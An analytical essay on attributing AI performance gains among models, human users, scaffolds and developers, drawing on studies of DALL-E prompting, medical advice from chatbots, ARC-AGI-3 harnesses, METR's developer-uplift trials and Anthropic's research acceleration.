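| **2010, old algorithm** | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| **2020, new algorithm** | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Within each year, all the teams use the same algorithm, so differences between teams account for 100% of the variance. Yet every team gained 30 points from one year to the other, and if their skill stayed the same, the new algorithm produced the whole gain. Pooling both years attributes 77% of the variance to the algorithm and 23% to the team, but these percentages still don't correctly divide the progress between them.

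The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the teams had kept the old algorithm and all become equally better at using it, the scores could have been the same. The whole 30 points would then be due to people's skill, but the variance within each year would be unchanged. Analysis of variance measures what makes the results in a particular collection differ, so a comparison made at one time can't detect an improvement in algorithms or skill that everyone shares.

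Each factor's share of the variance also depends on which outcomes a study includes. In MAQC-II, the outcome accounted for more than 65% of the variance and no other factor for more than 8%, partly because the organisers had deliberately included both an outcome that is easy to predict, a patient's sex, and a hard one, the survival of cancer patients. If all 13 outcomes had been equally difficult, the same teams and algorithms would have accounted for much larger shares.

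### From small classifiers to large models

The finding that algorithms hardly matter in defect prediction does not apply to large language models. More than 70% of the defect-prediction results came from long-established methods: decision trees, regression and Bayesian methods. Metrics such as a module's size may also contain too little information for a better algorithm to exploit. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with training compute, so most of it would not show up in a collection of small models.

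It is also unsafe to assume that the group effect is the same size for language models. Mertens and colleagues estimated developer effects of similar size for these models, but those effects also reflect private data and teacher models, whereas most of the defect-prediction groups worked with the same few public data collections. The range of skill is probably different too. Graduate students account for much of the spread in MAQC-II, and few companies would let a beginner run a training job that costs millions of dollars. On the other hand, if an experienced team makes a mistake in such a run, starting again costs far more than it would with a small classifier.

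It is also hard to tell skill from unreported choices in large language models, and probably harder than with k-nearest neighbours, because language models have many more settings and their developers have commercial reasons to keep them secret. When one company gets more from its compute than another, outsiders usually can't tell whether its engineers are better or know something that a competent rival could copy in a week.

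## The same model with different users and test setups

Users' skill is easier to study than builders' skill. Researchers can give the same finished model to hundreds of people at random, which nobody could afford to do with large training runs. They can also save what each user typed and run it again on another model. In one experiment, about half of the improvement that came with a new model was due to the users. In another, people using a model did much worse than the model did alone.

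### Old prompts on a new image generator

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing descriptions, or *prompts*, for one of OpenAI's image generators. Each person had one of 15 target pictures and 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth.

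The researchers assigned people at random to one of three systems, without telling them which:

- **DALL-E 2**, the older model.
- **DALL-E 3**, the newer model, with a hidden instruction to use each prompt as written. Some rewriting still happened, but much less than usual.
- **DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting**, its normal behaviour, in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrites the prompt first.

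Each prompt's score was the average similarity between the target and ten images generated from the prompt, as measured by CLIP, a neural network that converts images into lists of numbers. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer but had about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description and not padding.

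Because the prompts were longer, part of the gain may have come from the users. To measure that part, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows the scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 2** | 0 | +0.0084 |
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 3** | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

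Results from the old prompts improved by 0.0084 on the new model, so Jahani and colleagues credit 51% of the gain to the model and 49% to changes in the prompts. This split assumes that the model changes first. If the prompts change first, they contribute 0.0020, or 12%, and the model gets 88%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives about 70% to the model and 30% to the prompts. Most of the benefit of the new prompts depended on having a model that could follow them.

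The 49% estimate is also imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for the prompts' contribution, so prompts could account for anywhere from a small part of the gain to nearly all of it.

The users who made this contribution were not experts. They improved by trial and error in sessions that lasted a median of 22 minutes. Users' adaptation may therefore matter a great deal and still be easy to achieve, at least when they can immediately see how close each attempt is to the target.

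### Skilled and unskilled users

Jahani and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of how a user's skill combines with the quality of the system:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Q is the quality of the result, with a maximum of 1. The system's capacity is θ, the user's skill is s, and x is the effort spent on prompts. Each unit of effort costs the user k, so the user chooses x to maximise Q − kx. The best choice is the point where a little more effort adds exactly as much quality as it costs:

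x* = ln(θs / k) / (θs), which gives Q* = 1 − k / (θs)

The formula for Q* implies that better systems narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users. Suppose k is 0.1, an unskilled user has s = 0.5 and a skilled user has s = 1. With a system of capacity 0.4, the unskilled user reaches a quality of 0.50 and the skilled user reaches 0.75. If capacity doubles to 0.8, they reach 0.75 and 0.875 respectively, so the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

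As predicted, people who performed poorly benefited more from having DALL-E 3, and the trend was statistically significant. The published coefficients match the average gain only if performance is scored from 0 to 100. On that reading, the benefit was about 0.022 for the weakest users and 0.011 for the strongest.

The researchers also predicted that skilled users would gain less from the new model itself but more from adapting their prompts. Skilled users did gain less from the model, but their gains from adapting prompts did not differ significantly from those of less skilled users.

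The formula also fits poorly with the experiment's main result. The paper's explanation is that a more capable system encourages people to put more effort into their prompts. Under its equation for x*, this is true only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k, which means the optimal quality is below 63%. Beyond that point, people should put in less effort as the system improves, because they can get a good result with less work. In the example above, the skilled user's effort falls from 3.5 units to 2.6, so the change in prompting would by itself lower the quality slightly. The narrowing of the gap is therefore better treated as an observation about these two image generators than as confirmation of a general law. Any score with a maximum also leaves the best users less room to improve.

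Having GPT-4 rewrite the users' prompts automatically reduced the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. It received only the text and was meant to produce better images in general, whereas the users were trying to copy a specific picture exactly. A current model that can look at both the target and the generated image could compare them as the users did, so this result from December 2023 is weak evidence about what automation could do today.

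### Members of the public asking for medical advice

People had the opposite effect in a trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

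The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on internet search and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
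| **People using the models** | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| **Control group** | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The control group's 48% is an upper limit calculated from that published ratio. Across all four groups, 43% of answers gave the right action.

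In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, so their failure to name one accounts for about 26 percentage points of the drop. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. About 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

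Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, as saying that AI has the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". The models also contributed to the problem. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would also have asked about symptoms that a patient didn't think to mention.

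The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because the models tested alone received a complete description written by doctors, which no real patient has. But the researchers also had a language model play the patient and consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. They used the models better than the average person given the same written scenarios, although their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

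The trial ran from August to October 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models and members of the public. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, with no users involved, and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time.

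### When people add to a model and when they subtract

Medical training helps people use these models, but doctors using a model do not reliably outperform the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI outperformed doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

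A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, also described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, suggests that whether people improve on the AI's results depends on which of the two is better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. If that pattern holds, a person whose skill stays the same can go from helping to hindering as the model improves.

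Feedback probably matters as well. In the image experiment, people saw each result next to the target and could correct their next prompt, whereas participants in the medical trial received no feedback when they left out a symptom or ignored the right suggestion. The model also could not succeed at the image task without a person, because only the person could see the target. So neither experiment measures the user's share of AI performance in general.

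### What a scaffold supplies

The software around a model can change its score as much as the person using it does. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. The test scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* comes from ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the test.

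In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The run with the adapted scaffold cost about $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the standard one.

Besides providing tools, a scaffold (or harness) controls what a model remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what went wrong for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard one:

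1. After every move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
2. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages, and the model lost its earliest observations too.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. Nobody had retrained the model or given it any information about the games.

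Before that experiment, ARC Prize had examined recordings of two earlier models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was that a model correctly noticed what one action did but formed a false idea of how the game worked. Some of that confusion may have come from a scaffold that made models forget what they had already figured out, but without the later experiment it would have been easy to blame the model.

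Memory also made up for low reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard scaffold, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including "none".

### When the scaffold counts as part of the system

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard scaffold compares models on the same minimal interface, where each must decide what to write down, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

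But giving every model the same setup can favour some models over others, just as giving the optimizers Lion and AdamW the same setting favours whichever one it suits. For example, OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

Credit is easier to divide if we know whether the scaffold would be there in ordinary use and whether somebody wrote it for the task at hand. OpenAI's two settings are part of products that people use for all kinds of work, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the system and credit OpenAI's engineers for them. If a person wrote a program to solve one puzzle game and gave it to the model, the score would partly measure that person's understanding of the game.

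Sometimes the model writes such programs itself. In a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, people gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize still describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

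Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers object that rival developers can't use the adapted scaffold. That is a good reason not to rank companies by scores that use it, but a weaker objection to the idea that the standard score understates what a model can do, because other scaffolds have had similar effects. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports a score of 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Part of that difference could come from the choice of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% in its official result, both with the standard scaffold.

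### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Better models might need less help from a scaffold, because they can take better notes and recover from their own mistakes. The ARC-AGI-3 results are mixed on this:

| Model (2026) | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 2.9x |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 | 1.6x |
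| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 54.9% | 98.2% | 43.3 | 1.8x |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 | 1.4x |

The ratio had to fall, because no model can score above 100%. The difference in points is larger for all three newer models than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two Astra models, which are the closest comparison, the difference shrank from 37 points to 30 as the standard score rose. The adapted score had no room left to rise, so this test can't show whether a better scaffold would have helped the newer model more, though a harder test could.

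The models have also improved on the standard scaffold, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gains from better models and better scaffolds overlap, as the gains from DALL-E 3 and its new prompts did. The score rose by about 85 points from GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard scaffold to GPT-6.2 Sol with the adapted one. The new model accounts for 49% of that rise if its gain is counted first and 71% if the scaffold's gain is counted first. These shares are rough because the older model's scores come from the public games, which seem to be easier.

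Elaborate scaffolds don't always help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a prize-winning entry whose best run had all its extra components turned off. The change that helped GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly simple, and it worked because it removed a handicap.

The wording of a question appears to matter less than memory. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five recent models judged how urgently patients needed care. They averaged 63.6% with one question format and 70.1% with another. That 6.5-point difference is small compared with those in the table, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

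Results still vary between users, even with a model that has a perfect score on the puzzle games. The reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz collected were mostly negative. At the company Every, nobody who tried the model switched back to it, and the team found it stopped too soon on long programming jobs. Others reported excellent results on hard mathematical problems, and several found it worked best when another AI model gave it instructions and kept it on track. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, but they suggest that other models are already doing some of the operator's work.

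## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

The engineers who build AI models also use them at work. If a model lets an engineer finish in a day what used to take a week, part of the engineer's apparent skill comes from the model. Estimates of this speedup for software and AI developers range from below 1x, which is a slowdown, to 12x. Much of the spread comes from whether a study measures task time, code output, developers' own impressions, or how fast a company's models improve.

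### Two trials with working programmers

The most careful measurement found that AI made programmers slower. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the experiment with 16 open-source developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

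Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two Claude models then among the best available. The 246 jobs averaged about two hours, and the developers earned $150 an hour.

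Listing the jobs before the coin flip was important. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done, for example by writing the same function at greater length.

The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to large, mature projects and people who know them well. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

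METR reports the percentage change in time, so a negative number means AI saved time. METR sometimes writes "a speedup of −18%", which means 18% less time, or an uplift of 1 / 0.82 = 1.22x. The table converts METR's main results to uplifts, including those of a second trial.

| | Change in time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers believed, early 2025** | −20% | | 1.25x |
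| **First trial, 16 developers** | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| **Second trial, 10 returning developers** | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| **Second trial, 47 new developers** | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR's main worry was that the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the trial.

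Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because a coin flip might rule out using AI. Another completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

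Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, an uplift of 1.47x. If the developer keeps those four jobs out of the trial, the trial will show no uplift. Because this kind of selection can hide uplift, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also believes, from talking to participants, that AI was helping them more than it had a year earlier.

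Some developers started an AI agent on one job and worked on something else until it finished, which made their hours hard to count. Others said they produced different work with AI, with more tests or documentation, so jobs done with and without AI did not always end in the same product.

Because a coin flip decided which jobs each developer did with AI, the comparison helps separate the tool's effect from the developer's programming skill. A better programmer got better results both with and without AI, which did not make the tool look better. Skill at using AI, however, affects only the jobs done with it, so it can still change the measured effect. In the first trial, 93% of the developers had used chatbots but only 44% had used Cursor, so the 19% slowdown describes early 2025 tools used by developers with that experience.

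The change between the trials is even harder to interpret. By the second trial, the returning developers had better tools and more practice with them, and METR did not separate these effects by having them use the early 2025 tools again. Some may also have got worse at programming without AI. One compared doing so to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers become slower without AI, measured uplift rises even when the tools stay the same.

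### What developers report

Companies that build AI have mostly measured this speedup by surveying their staff. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimated an average coding uplift of 1.25x at first and 4x seven months later, in April 2026. An uplift of 1.25x is equivalent to a 20% cut in time. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them that much time when it was slowing them down.

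The increase is harder to dismiss than either figure. If people always overestimate by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the comparison, and uplift still rose 3.2-fold. For error alone to explain the rise, the factor by which staff overestimated their speed would have had to roughly triple in seven months. Some worsening is plausible, because a programmer who has used agents for a year remembers less clearly how long a job takes by hand than one who did it that way a month ago.

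By October the figure had reached about 12x among staff using Anthropic's newest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. These answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into answering and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR had criticised an earlier staff survey in May 2026 for its sample size, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

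METR's own survey, also from May, asked how AI had changed the value of people's work, which can grow more slowly than the amount. The average estimate was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, probably because they knew about the trial in which developers had misjudged AI's effect. People's estimates of their uplift therefore likely depend in part on what they have read about it.

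### What the code records show

Records of finished work do not rely on people's memories. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public, Epoch AI tried to improve on counting lines of code. For each of 7,524 merged changes, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make it by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread those hours over the days the contributor worked on the change, and totaled the hours for each day for 41 core contributors.

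| Quarter | Days worked | At least 12 hours of manual work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025, second (partial)** | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| **2025, third** | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| **2025, fourth** | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| **2026, first** | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| **2026, second (partial)** | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer can sustain 24 hours of manual work a day, so days in the last column are a sign of AI's help. Epoch AI's headline compares 8% in mid-2026 with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% was two days out of 101. The rise from about 1% in the second half of 2025 to 8% is better supported. Three quarters of working days from April to June 2026 still produced less than 12 hours' worth of manual work.

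The estimates are rough. The three models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Nobody checked the estimates for Codex against people doing the work by hand.

Even perfect estimates would exaggerate the benefit, because people build different things when building takes less time. Suppose an engineer without AI would spend a day on an important fix. With AI, the same day produces the fix and two useful internal tools that would each have taken another day. That looks like a 3x uplift, since three days' work was done in one. But the engineer would not have spent two days on those tools without AI, so they were worth less than two days. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved.

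The Codex data also can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the people using it. Between 2025 and 2026 the models improved, the engineers learned to direct them, and the group of contributors may have changed. METR assigned AI use by coin flip, so it can compare the same developers working with and without AI. Epoch AI compares one period with another and has no engineers working without AI over the same months.

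### From faster coding to faster research

Coding is only part of AI research, so doubling its speed does not double the speed of the whole. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the speedup of the whole is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the coding shrinks to 6% of the original total while the other work still takes 40%. The project then takes 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast.

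Applying the formula to the three figures from Anthropic's staff shows how much depends on the share:

| Share of work sped up | 1.25x on that share | 4x | 12x | If that share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 1.06x | 1.29x | 1.38x | 1.43x |
| **60%** | 1.14x | 1.82x | 2.22x | 2.5x |
| **90%** | 1.22x | 3.08x | 5.71x | 10x |

If AI speeds up just the coding, and coding is 60% of the work, raising the coding speedup from 4x to 12x makes the whole project only 22% faster. Increasing the share of the work that AI speeds up helps far more. A tool that also helps choose experiments could therefore matter more than one that writes code faster.

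The share p has to be based on how people spent their time before they had AI. In the tenfold speedup example, coding shrinks from 60% of the project's time to 13%. Anyone who estimated p from a researcher's current time diary would wrongly conclude that coding was a small part of the work and that AI could not have helped much.

The formula also implies that the remaining human skill becomes more valuable when AI speeds up the coding. Suppose a researcher's good taste lets them choose and interpret experiments in half the time a colleague takes. Their whole project goes 1.25 times as fast as the colleague's without AI, but 1.77 times as fast when AI does the coding for both at ten times the speed, because little else is left to slow the project down. The new tool and the new way of using it reinforced each other in the same way.

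The actual speedup can be higher or lower than the formula gives. A researcher can gain more than 2.2x by starting a second project while the first one runs, or by writing code for checks that would once have taken too long. A team that writes experiments ten times as fast may gain less if those experiments just wait in a longer queue for the same processors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies limited computing power for experiments and training runs that last months as the two main obstacles to rapid acceleration, though it suggests developers may find ways around them.

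### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Because of these complications, METR also tried to measure the end result, which is how fast a company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

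METR first checked whether progress had sped up, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale of ability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. That range is the staff's opinion rather than a calculated interval, and they disagreed among themselves. METR had previously considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute.

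The estimate depends on the method and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. One of METR's explanations for the lower figure is that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR's main estimate is higher than the 1.7x Anthropic had published for an earlier set of models because it includes newer, unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

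METR relied much more on judgement in the second step, which was to find the cause of the acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not begin growing faster. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, a share of 80% attributes 0.8 of the increase to AI. The staff contributed more than the remaining 0.2. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so most of the new pace would be lost without the researchers. Uplift is measured against what people could do alone, so everything they achieve beyond that with the tool counts as the tool's contribution,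 including any gains that come from the researchers' skill in using it.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. The terms of the investigation let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Estimates of Anthropic's compute-equivalent gain before and after October 2025 would be especially useful, because they would show whether the company's methods had improved faster after that date or only its test scores had.

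METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that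 worry METR.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Outside access revealed that the private version of the same document described a factor above 2 as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

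### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Sceptics have mostly accepted that Anthropic's scores rose faster but questioned whether AI assistance was the reason. One possible explanation is a one-off increase in model size. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in the spring of 2026. Todd noted at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. An unusually big training run brings future progress forward, but developers can't keep increasing the size of training runs at that rate. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and might just have been catching up.

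METR's access to compute data makes the first of these explanations less likely, although a jump could still account for part of the rise. A commenter on *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted quite well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than 1.9x.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the company trained them to reason, not because of coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in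 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate might be too high. OpenAI's engineers had coding agents too, and the Codex contributors were producing far more code by 2026, yet in nostalgebraist's reading, progress in OpenAI's models sped up only once, in 2024. If that is right, a large increase in code did not bring a comparable increase in the rate of progress. However, public scores may miss OpenAI's unreleased models, and Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x.

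Future scores could help decide between the two accounts. A change in training method should produce one bend in the trend and then a straight line, which is roughly what OpenAI's scores look like. Uplift that keeps growing should make the line bend further upwards. METR mentions signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently increased again, which favours the growing-uplift account, but a few months of data are weak evidence.

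In any case, forecasters who expected a smaller speedup have had to reconsider. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, while METR's range starts at 1.3x.

Another dispute is over whether the index measures the right thing. Its tasks have answers that are easy to check, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tasks greatly overstate AI's ability to do real research. He writes that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter jobs than benchmark trends would predict, and that the gap is widening. He had little comparable data from Anthropic. METR shares part of Naam's concern, so it limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the acceleration extends beyond them.

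METR's coin-flip experiment isolates the effect of AI, but only on jobs that take a few hours. Its investigation covers a whole company but has no comparison group. A company could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning research teams to use either its newest model or last year's for a few months, and comparing what they discovered. It would have to persuade half of its researchers to accept the older model, and METR struggled to get open-source developers to give up AI for half of their tasks even though it paid them $50 an hour.

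## Contests between people with tools, and whether the stronger tool decides

A developer whose models improve twice as fast as before could end up with a far stronger AI system than anyone else has. The argument that such a developer would dominate everyone else often runs together three claims:

- **A stronger tool beats a weaker one** when each works alone.
- **Its holder beats more skilled people who lack it**, even if they have weaker tools of their own.
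- **It needs no skilled operator**, so whoever holds it gets its full strength.

### The premises of the dominance argument

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. One party gets a much stronger AI system than its rivals and keeps the lead long enough to use it.
2. That system beats weaker systems.
3. Rivals can't make up the difference with skill, or with skill and weaker systems combined.
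4. The holder doesn't need scarce, skilled people to run the system.
5. Winning these contests gives the holder lasting power over the losers.

If much of a system's performance comes from its operators, a rival with better operators can make up for a weaker system, and the holder of the stronger system has to find good operators too. Whether one party can get far ahead depends more on money, since compute seems to be the main source of performance at the frontier. Testing an AI system can't show whether winning brings lasting power, because that depends on politics and law.

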